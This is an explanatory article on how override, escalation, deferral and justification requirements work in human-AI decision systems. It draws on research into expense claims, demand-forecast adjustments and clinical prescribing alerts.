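# Escalation, override and deferral in human-AI decision systems

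## What override, escalation and deferral mean

Many organisations let an AI system and a person share a decision. Usually the AI proposes something, such as a diagnosis, a sales forecast or a code change, and a person accepts, modifies or rejects it. In other systems, the AI handles most cases alone and passes the rest to a person. Lawmakers have begun to require such arrangements. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. But people may never use their power to overrule the AI, or may use it often and make decisions worse.

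In an office that pays travel expenses, for example, an AI system might read each claim and its receipts and propose to pay or refuse it. A clerk sees the proposal and makes the final decision. The clerk is the operator, the person who works with an AI system and can accept, change or stop what it proposes. An override is an operator's decision to replace or reject the AI system's output, such as when the AI proposes to refuse a taxi fare and the clerk pays it anyway.

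Escalation means passing a case, question or problem to someone with more authority or knowledge, as when an unsure clerk sends the claim to the finance manager. The AI system can also escalate, for instance when it cannot read a receipt. Deferral means leaving a decision to the other party, so the word is ambiguous unless the writer specifies who defers to whom. The clerk defers to the AI by approving whatever it proposes, while the AI defers to the clerk by making no proposal and leaving the claim open.

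Suppose the finance manager now requires clerks to type in a reason before they pay a claim that the AI proposed to refuse. This is a justification requirement, a rule that someone must record a reason before an override, or another departure from the recommended course, takes effect. Its value depends on response quality, which is how good the final decisions are, judged by outcomes or expert review. The number of overrides does not measure response quality, because it can fall while the decisions get worse.

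### The parts of an arrangement

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when something is wrong. The interventions it lists include correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision. It adds that people can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have the power to take it. Whether an operator has both depends on details the designer must settle in advance.

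One such detail is the trigger, which may be a fixed threshold (every claim above 500 euros), the operator's own doubt, a complaint from the claimant, or a mathematical rule that compares the AI's likely error with the person's. A trigger that fires too readily causes alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they get too many warnings, many of them unimportant.

Someone must then receive the case, and the right person depends on the fault. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three roles. Overseers correct single outputs in real time, developers watch results over many cases and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The clerk can pay one wrongly refused taxi fare, but if the AI refuses every receipt from one taxi company, someone with the authority to change the system has to notice the pattern.

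The recipient also needs information, though more of it can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw the verdicts it had reached from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone. The extra detail made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but less likely to override wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The change came from cases where the separate verdicts agreed. Participants took agreement as a sign of accuracy, although the experimenters had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed.

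If the system requires a justification, the designer must decide what counts as a reason. A drop-down code is quick, while free text can hold more but may still be useless to a reader. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that a record should state the condition under which the decision would have gone the other way, in a form that a third party can test. For example, an auditor can check "Paid because the meeting ended after the last train" against the timetable, but has no way to check "Claim looks fine". Lumbroso supports the proposal with illustrations from software projects, not a controlled comparison.

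Who reads the reasons also matters. An audience might make operators more careful, or more eager to look independent. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which a treatment that played on participants' concern for their image made them follow AI advice 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew the advice was 85% accurate. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2%, which is consistent with their replacing advice that was right 85% of the time with answers of their own that were right about 25% of the time.

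Every escalation needs a time limit and a default action for when nobody answers. An expenses office might pay a claim automatically after three days, or hold it until someone looks. Automatic payment lets bad claims through when staff are busy, while holding makes honest claimants wait. In other systems a wait may be dangerous, as when a self-driving car is stopped in traffic. In a busy office the default may decide many of the difficult cases, so it deserves as much thought as the instructions to the clerks.

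### The four outcomes and the error formula

The AI's proposal is either right or wrong, and the operator either follows or overrides it. The table shows how 1,000 expense claims might divide among these four outcomes, using invented numbers.

| | Operator follows the AI | Operator overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (900 claims) | 855 correct decisions | 45 errors |
| AI wrong (100 claims) | 40 errors | 60 correct decisions |

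Appropriate reliance means following the AI system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so it covers the 855 correct proposals that were approved and the 60 wrong ones that were overridden. Researchers call approving the 40 wrong proposals overreliance and overriding the 45 correct ones underreliance. Both terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the system, a distinction that *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses. A clerk may distrust the system and still approve its proposals to save time.

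Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough, is one cause of overreliance, and expertise does not remove it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They independently varied whether the score was labelled as coming from a human or an AI and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating with the AI label than with the human label.

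Overreliance can be a rational choice rather than a bias. In the model of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), solving a case independently takes time or mental effort. It is worthwhile only if the improvement in the chance of being right, multiplied by what is at stake, outweighs that time or effort. A rational operator may therefore follow the AI even while knowing that independent work would be more accurate.

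The two kinds of error combine in a simple formula:

**final error = AI error rate × share of AI errors not caught + AI accuracy × share of correct outputs wrongly overridden**

In the expenses office example, the AI is wrong in 10% of cases. Clerks catch 60% of its errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct outputs. The final error rate is (10% × 40%) + (90% × 5%) = 4% + 4.5% = 8.5%, slightly lower than the AI's 10% alone. The table adds two possible effects of a justification requirement.

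| Arrangement | AI errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Clerk, no reason required | 60% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Reason required, both kinds of override halved | 30% | 2.5% | 9.25% |
| Reason required, mainly bad overrides removed | 55% | 1% | 5.4% |

Halving both kinds of override removes 30 good ones and 22.5 bad ones per 1,000 claims, so the office makes more errors than before. In the last row, the rule removes only 5 good overrides and 36 bad ones. A justification requirement improves decisions if it deters a larger number of bad overrides than good ones.

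The effect of reducing overrides therefore depends heavily on what share of them were mistakes. In the used-car experiment, the advice was right in 75% of trials by design. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. By the formula, their final error was 36.1%, against 25% for the AI alone. Halving both kinds of override would have cut the error to about 30.6%. This rule harms the invented expenses office, but it would have helped these participants because most of their overrides were mistakes.

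An organisation that counts only overrides cannot tell whether they make decisions more or less accurate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. With the same override rate, final accuracy is 100% if people override only the wrong outputs and 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

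The formula assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it. This holds when there are only two options, such as paying or refusing. With more than two, an operator can replace one wrong answer with another, and the true error is then higher than the formula gives.

### Experiments on deciding first and on giving reasons

To make operators check more carefully, researchers have tried "cognitive forcing", or interrupting people so that they think before they accept advice. In an influential early experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button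 to see the advice.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people who were shown its advice from the start agreed with it, compared with 48% under the three forcing designs combined. The right ingredient was found by 8% of the first group and 27% of the second. People working without AI found it 49% of the time, so wrong advice still lowered accuracy considerably under the forcing designs. In both advised groups, about a quarter of answers were wrong but differed from the AI's, a case the error formula leaves out.

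The forcing designs improved accuracy when the advice was wrong, but across all questions, accuracy was no better than with immediate advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the gain cannot be attributed to deciding first in particular. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average, they liked the two groups of designs about equally, but they tended to do better against wrong advice with the systems they liked less. A designer who chooses an interface by user ratings could easily pick one that protects less well against wrong advice.

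Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test of having people decide before seeing AI advice, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one of their three experiments, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right in 92.5% of cases. In one condition, participants saw the advice together with the faces. In another, they answered first and saw the advice only if it contradicted their answer.

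The results fit the error formula closely. With immediate advice, participants accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of trials and rejected correct advice in 5.58%, for a final error of 7.7%. When they answered before seeing the advice, these rates were 0.9% and 4.01%. But in a further 1.92% of trials, the participant's first answer was wrong in the same way as the AI's, so there was no disagreement to prompt them to reconsider. These shared errors brought the final error to 6.83%, which was not statistically significantly different from the error with immediate advice.

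Participants also became attached to their first answers. They switched in only 44% of the cases where the AI contradicted them, and they followed correct advice less often than people who had seen it from the start. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

A duty to give reasons, by contrast, applies after the advice has appeared. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested one in a university data science course. Each student drafted a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and four contained planted flaws, such as an invented theory with invented references. In the main comparison of 129 students, half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

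Requiring students to write reasons reduced their acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. They accepted 86% of sound suggestions when they had to write reasons and 81% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Making students decide on each suggestion separately had little effect by itself. Of the students who did this without writing reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% in a third group that had an "accept all" option and 16% of those who had to write reasons.

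Many of the reasons had little substance. Students justified flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some pasted the same words under several decisions. Even correct rejections were often poorly justified. Only 14 students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false, while 18 rejected it solely because it did not suit their argument. Writing reasons also took time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the delay. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally encounter. Tao and colleagues also did not assess whether the revised proposals were better.

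Laboratory results on such measures vary widely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, reduced it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, who may have less reason than a doctor or a judge to rely on their own judgement.

The classroom experiment also differs from many justification requirements in that students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so both choices took the same amount of writing. If a rule requires reasons only for overrides, agreeing takes less effort. If operators weigh effort as *When Thinking Pays Off* assumes, such a rule will push them towards the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong, and the improvement that Tao and colleagues measured may not appear.

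## Business forecasts: recording a reason before changing a prediction

Companies that make or sell goods have to estimate demand in advance to decide how much to produce and stock. Software usually calculates a first forecast for each product from its past sales. A demand planner, who is the operator here, then reviews the forecast and may change it. The planner may have information that the software lacks, for instance that a supermarket will run a promotion next month.

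In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin (2021) describe forecasting at the British subsidiary of an American drug company, which they studied over 15 years. Three logistics managers prepared forecasts for about 350 products. If the software's trend line looked wrong, they could move it with a mouse. They then took the forecasts to 17 review meetings a month, where product managers and others could change the figures again. The meetings alone took about 80 person-hours a month.

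Overrides are convenient to study in forecasting because later sales show whether each change helped. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 500 units, the planner raises this to 560, and the company sells 480. The planner's forecast is wrong by 80 units and the software's by 20. A change in the right direction can also make the forecast worse if it is too large. If the company had sold 520 units, any forecast above 540 would have been worse than the software's. Response quality therefore depends on the size of an override as well as the decision to make one, and the error formula for two-option decisions does not include size.

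### Large and small changes in four companies

The drug company was one of four supply-chain companies in a larger study, along with a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the sales that followed for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an article for practitioners, reports that planners changed 75% of the forecasts, and 91% at the food manufacturer.

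Outside the retailer, the changes helped on average, lowering the mean absolute percentage error (the average size of the error as a percentage of actual sales) by 3.6 percentage points. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute mainly to optimism. They calculate that if planners had been able only to lower forecasts, the gain would have been over 20 points.

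At the drug company, however, Fildes and Goodwin found that upward changes of every size made forecasts less accurate on average.

The retailer's results looked far worse, as upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. However, its planners were often estimating the stock needed to prevent a shortage, which is higher than expected sales, and they called both figures "forecasts". The overrides looked bad partly because they estimated a different quantity, and recorded reasons might have made that clear.

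The difference between large and small changes probably reflects what planners know when they make them. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they have good information. Small changes often have weaker grounds. Planners see patterns in random movements, or they half-believe a rumour and adjust the forecast part of the way. Some adjust figures slightly to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then get tired and accept the later ones.

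Requiring planners to give a reason could stop many of these small changes, because a planner who merely feels that the figure looks low has little to write, while one who knows about a promotion can name it in a few words. The rule may do less to prevent optimistic increases, because "promotion next month" is an acceptable reason even when the planner overestimates the promotion's effect.

### Goodwin's test of three designs

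Goodwin (2000) tested whether small alterations to the procedure could prevent unnecessary changes. Participants received statistical forecasts for simulated data in which foreseeable special events disturbed a regular pattern. The experiment compared three designs:

- The statistical forecast stood unless the participant explicitly asked to change it.
- The participant had to record a reason for changing it.
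- The participant entered an adjustment to the forecast, such as "plus 50", instead of a new forecast.

The first two designs improved accuracy, and the third was less successful. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Against your better judgment?* that the second design, which required a reason, reduced unnecessary changes from 85% to 35% and the median percentage error from 10.0% to 3.6%. (The match with the 3.6-point gain in the four companies is a coincidence.) These errors are lower than a company could expect, because Goodwin compared the forecasts with the underlying pattern in the data, excluding the added random noise.

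*Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) reports that the rule did not make participants less inclined to make beneficial changes. The rule therefore deterred more bad overrides than good ones.

Fildes and Goodwin suggest several explanations. People who must give a reason may feel more accountable. This effect could be stronger when colleagues can read the reason, as in the prescribing trials in the next section. Writing may also make people think about their grounds, or the extra effort may deter them when they expect little benefit. The success of the first design suggests that effort or interruption explains at least part of the effect, since participants in that group did not have to give a reason. Goodwin and colleagues note that even having to answer the question "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary changes. A company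 could try that question first, since answering it takes planners almost no time.

### Blocking small changes or warning against them

If small changes to forecasts are mostly useless, a company could forbid them. Goodwin and colleagues tested this with 130 business students, who forecast demand for one product over 41 simulated months. Nine months had a sales promotion, and seven others had only rumours or managers' hunches. One group could change forecasts freely. The software blocked small changes for a second group. A third group saw a warning if they tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, or to leave it unchanged in a month with one.

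The block made forecasts worse. In months with rumours, participants who were blocked from making a small change made a larger one two-thirds of the time, and 79% of those larger changes did not improve accuracy. The block also discouraged some useful changes in promotion months. The table shows the average error, again measured against the underlying pattern.

| Arrangement | Average error |
|---|---|
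| Statistical forecasts, unchanged | 22.4% |
| Participants change forecasts freely | 23.4% |
| Software blocks small changes | 27.1% |
| Software warns against unsuitable choices | 23.4% |

The warnings had little effect because participants usually ignored them. When the system advised against a change, they went ahead about 77% of the time, even though they had to press a button to confirm it. This seems to conflict with Goodwin's earlier result, in which requiring people to request a change explicitly was enough to help. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the warning appeared after participants had made up their minds. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that they may have resented the challenge.

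The two experiments also had very different rates of overriding to begin with. In the later one, students who could change forecasts freely tried to do so in only 21% of ordinary months. In the earlier one, the rate of unnecessary changes without a reason requirement was 85%. A rule can prevent far fewer changes when people already leave most forecasts alone, so the large effect found in 2000 may apply better to a company like the food manufacturer than to one whose planners rarely intervene.

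### Merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer

Students in a laboratory can't call suppliers for information, and their mistakes cost no money. A field experiment at an American car parts retailer measured how overrides by experienced staff affected profit. The retailer had introduced a tool that recommended removing poorly performing products from each store. Its merchants, who decided what the stores should stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations.

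George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how the retailer tested whether the merchants were right. The retailer carried out their overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Randomisation let the retailer separate the effect of overriding from differences between the products that merchants chose to keep and those they let go.

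*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The effect depended on the age of the product. The overrides increased profitability by more than 23% for new products with growing sales, but reduced it for products with stable or declining sales, which made up most of the range.

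New products have little sales history for an algorithm to use, but merchants can get information elsewhere. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore sees early demand that doesn't appear in the retailer's data. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers often exchange such information.

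A rule that reduced all overrides equally would probably have raised this retailer's total profit but lost the gains on new parts. The retailer might do better to accept overrides for new parts and require a reason only for old ones. The trial supports that idea only indirectly, if at all, because it randomised whether overrides took effect, not whether merchants had to explain them.

An honest reason for an override may still be a poor one. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of managers who could override a model's advice on what stores should stock. At company-owned stores, 7% of their overrides were downward, which usually meant leaving out a recommended product. At independent stores, 37% were downward, in line with the owners' preferences. These overrides made stocking decisions worse. A manager could truthfully record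 "the owner does not want it" and still lose sales.

### Newer studies and AI forecasts

Much of the older evidence comes from simple statistical methods. But when the software makes fewer errors, planners have fewer chances to improve a forecast and more chances to spoil a good one. They appear to adapt somewhat. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one, and found that users made smaller changes as the system improved.

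In two laboratory experiments, the same researchers found that people react more strongly to errors when they believe the forecast comes from an AI system, even if it performs identically to a traditional model. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more of AI and are therefore more disappointed when it fails. If so, a pause or a request for a reason might be most useful just after a conspicuous error, when planners are likely to overreact.

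Planners may not be able to tell when they have useful information. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. The researchers found little evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and concluded that they often responded to irrelevant cues. Planners might sincerely record such a cue as their reason for a change. In the same data, a statistical correction for the planners' usual biases improved the forecasts without relying on planners to recognise their own mistakes.

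Escalation to a supervisor also has weaknesses. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, studied an arrangement in which an AI system makes a forecast, a planner accepts or revises it, and a supervisor chooses the final version. Supervisors were too optimistic about the revisions, even though the experimenters had told them how likely a revision was to improve a forecast.

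Developers are also building AI systems to do the planner's part of the work. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) presents a language-model agent that may revise a forecast only through a restricted set of actions backed by evidence. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes a system that adjusts forecasts using its experience of similar periods. In tests on data from the American electricity grid operator PJM, some of its adjustments went in the wrong direction and others made accurate forecasts worse. Requiring a reason cannot filter out unnecessary adjustments like these, because earlier periods generally supported them and no information available at the time showed that the new period would be different.

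### Empty reasons and lasting effects

Goodwin's experiment does not show whether the benefit lasts once the rule becomes routine, or whether people learn to type something meaningless. Company records give reason for concern. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, nearly 64% of forecasters said they documented their reasons for changes. But in the companies the researchers visited, many recorded reasons were unintelligible shorthand, and no company had sorted them into searchable categories. In Tao and colleagues' classroom experiment, some students gave empty reasons even within a single assignment.

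Workload makes it more tempting. The retailer in the four-company study had four forecasters, who together produced over 26,000 forecasts a week and changed about 8% of them. If each change had required a reason, each forecaster would have had to write more than 500 reasons a week.

Planners may also supply detailed reasons that are wrong. At one of the drug company's meetings, someone asked why sales had been low in October and high in November. A colleague replied that wholesalers usually built up their stocks in November, then admitted that this had not happened the year before. "Wholesalers building stock" would look like a good entry in a reason box, but the change in sales might have been random.

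A company can find such reasons only by comparing the changes with later sales. Supply Chain Trend (2024) recommends attaching a reason code to each change, so that planners can receive reports on their bias for each reason. If changes coded "promotion" are regularly too high, for example, the planner can learn to make them smaller. The company must also keep the software's original forecast. The drug company had not done so, and Fildes and Goodwin had to reconstruct the figures with similar software. They estimated that the managers' changes to the first forecasts, before the review meetings, had reduced the median error only from 14.8% to 14.5%. The managers had no measurements of this effect, and the company kept the system until 2015.

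## Prescribing: written justifications and override reasons

Goodwin tested requiring a reason in a short forecasting experiment with simulated data. Medical researchers have tested it in randomised trials with practising doctors, some lasting a year or more. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert, for instance if the drug interacts with one the patient already takes. Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, unlike the alerts that a language model writes for clinics in Kenya, but the doctor is still an operator in the usual sense.

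Some systems ask the doctor to type a reason that colleagues can read, but many more ask the doctor to pick a reason from a list.

### Antibiotics: a typed reason in the patient's record

Viruses cause most colds and coughs, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. Doctors often prescribe them anyway, partly because patients expect to leave with a medicine. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describe a prompt meant to discourage this:

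1. The doctor orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis that does not call for one, such as a common cold or acute bronchitis.
2. A message appears with a one-line summary of the guideline.
3. A doctor who still wants to prescribe the antibiotic ticks a box and types a reason. There are no ready-made reasons to choose from.
4. The reason goes into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it. The message warns the doctor of this.
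5. If the doctor leaves the box empty, the record reads "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
6. If the doctor cancels the order, nothing goes into the record.

The prompt does not appear for patients with conditions such as heart failure, because the guidelines may not apply to them. It is also milder than a strict requirement, because a doctor can still prescribe without typing a justification, and the only consequence is an awkward sentence in the record.

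*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports the researchers' first trial of the prompt, at a single clinic in Chicago. They randomised 28 clinicians to receive the prompt or not, and separately randomised them to two other measures, a list of alternative treatments and a monthly email comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of the clinic's best performers. Over a year, the prompt had no detectable effect on antibiotic prescribing for infections that did not need it. The odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29. The data were therefore compatible with the prompt more than halving the odds of a prescription or more than doubling them.

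The pilot could show so little because inappropriate prescribing fell sharply in every group. It fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2%, leaving only 46 such prescriptions in the trial year. Even the four clinicians who received none of the measures cut their rate from 12.3% to 3.4%. All 28 clinicians had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. They also worked in the same clinic, so those with the prompt could influence the others.

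The larger trial avoided this last problem by randomising whole practices, each in its own building. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, studied 248 clinicians at 47 practices around Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. Each practice received none, one or several of the same three measures. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for infections that did not need them.

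| Measure | Start | Month 18 | Change relative to control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Typed justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points (−7.8 to +0.1) |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points (−6.9 to −1.6) |

The justification prompt clearly helped, but most of the fall in its group would probably have happened without it, since the control practices improved by 11 points. Accounts of the trial sometimes overlook the control group's improvement. *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, a University of Southern California news item by Hedt and Gersema, gives the benefit over the control group as 16 to 18 points, which is the total fall before subtracting that improvement.

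After 18 months, the researchers ended all the interventions and followed the practices for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. (The starting figures differ slightly from those in the table, probably because the follow-up used its own statistical model.) The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians who had received the comparison emails still had a significantly lower rate than the control group, at 6.3%. The researchers suggest that clinicians may quickly notice when a prompt stops appearing. An organisation that wants the benefit of a justification requirement should therefore expect to keep it permanently.

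Both trials judged response quality by whether the prescription matched the guideline for the recorded diagnosis. A doctor could get around that measure by recording a different diagnosis, for example sinusitis instead of a cold. The pilot's researchers looked for such a shift in diagnoses and found no sign of one.

### Drug alerts: a reason from a list

Alerts about drug interactions usually demand less of the doctor. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined a system used by 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. For the most dangerous combinations, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs to continue. Minor interactions produced a notice that did not interrupt. In between were combinations likely to cause serious injury, for which the doctor could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing one of these reasons:

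- The doctor will monitor the patient in the way the alert advises
- The doctor will change the dose to follow the advice
- The patient has taken both drugs together before without trouble
- No other suitable drug is available
- "Other", with a box for details

Over three years, doctors and other prescribers overrode 60% of the 24,849 alerts in this middle group. Slight and colleagues had experts review eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. The experts judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate. Because the sample came only from the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, it does not show what share of all overrides were inappropriate.

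The recorded reasons did little to help distinguish appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. Prescribers chose "other" 98 times but typed an explanation in only 18 cases, or 3.6% of all overrides. The most common choice, "will monitor as recommended", described a plan more than a reason for the override. Among the appropriate overrides with this reason, patient records showed that monitoring took place in only 35.5%, even though the system let prescribers order the test immediately.

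Prescribers who left the box empty may still have had a reason. In 70 of the 80 cases where they chose "other" and typed nothing, reviewers found a possible justification elsewhere in the patient's notes, most often that the patient had received both drugs before. Prescribers may have seen no point in writing it down again.

Kidney alerts, which warn that a patient's kidneys may not clear a drug fast enough, produced worse results in the same practices. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts, and that only 29.4% of the 289 overrides they reviewed were appropriate. By far the most common reason prescribers gave was that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past, and reviewers judged only about a third of those overrides appropriate. Prescribers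 can plausibly give that reason for almost any repeat prescription without thinking about the patient's kidneys.

The appropriateness figures of 68% for interactions and 29% for kidney alerts come from the same practices in the same years. Appropriateness varies even more across hospitals. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall. For drug interactions alone, individual studies reported shares from 0% to 95%. Each study set its own criteria, so some of this variation reflects the reviewers' standards rather than the doctors' decisions.

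Five studies in the review looked for adverse drug events, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in them.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, which should make people who see more alerts override a larger share of them. In Cho and colleagues' data, which fit this pattern, prescribers who received at most 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 70% of them, while the 40 who received more overrode 90.5%. But the comparison cannot show that more alerts caused the higher override rate. Overriding may also lead to more alerts, because a doctor who overrides one may get it again at the next repeat prescription.

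The practices' 1,718 prescribers received 197,288 medication alerts of all kinds over the three years. That is an average of about 38 a year each, which is not a particularly large number. The hospitals had also removed many unimportant warnings in advance. Prescribers still overrode most of the interaction and kidney alerts, so the number of alerts probably does not fully explain the overrides.

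The prescribers who overrode alerts most often were not clearly worse at judging when to do so. Among prescribers with more than 20 kidney alerts, Cho and colleagues compared the 25 with the highest override rates to the rest. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the top 25's overrides appropriate, compared with 31.6% of the others'. A hospital that used override rates to pick doctors for retraining would find many bad overrides among them, at nearly the same rate as among the doctors it didn't pick.

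*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports on alerts in New York University's health system that suggested doctors reduce or change diabetes drugs for patients aged 75 and over, for whom intensive treatment can be dangerous. A randomised trial of these alerts and related tools found no significant effect on prescribing. When other alerts appeared during the same visit, the odds that a clinician acted on the diabetes alert were about 32% lower (95% interval 16% to 44%). This comparison is observational, and visits with many alerts probably also involve sicker patients and less time.

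Clinicians could comment on an alert but did not have to, and they commented on only 764 of 66,634 alerts, or about 1%. Yet the comments were more informative than most of the reasons that Slight and colleagues found. In 308 of them, clinicians disagreed with the guideline, often because they thought the patient was at little risk of overtreatment. In another 203, they complained that the alert did not fit their work, for instance because a different doctor was responsible for the patient's diabetes. The hospital can fix that problem by sending the alert to someone else. Clinicians who choose to comment are not typical, so designers cannot tell from the comments how common each problem was, but they can use them to find problems to investigate.

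Showing fewer alerts is the obvious way to reduce fatigue, and override data can help choose which to remove. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with types such as duplicate-drug and allergy warnings, because expert reviewers judged a large proportion of those overrides appropriate. Choosing by override rate alone would also remove the kidney alerts, which doctors usually should have followed.

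### A near-absolute block on one drug combination

A hospital can make warnings harder to override if doctors ignore them. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that did this for the warning against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

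The researchers randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians. In the intervention group, the system blocked orders for the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering one specific reason, preventing a type of pneumonia. Clinicians used that reason only seven times. In the control group, pharmacists followed the hospitals' existing practice of phoning the clinician about the risk.

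Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when an alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

The trial's review board stopped it early because four patients in the intervention group did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. The alerts had involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected. The patients' records showed no resulting harm, but the board considered the delays serious. According to Penn Medicine, the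 same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

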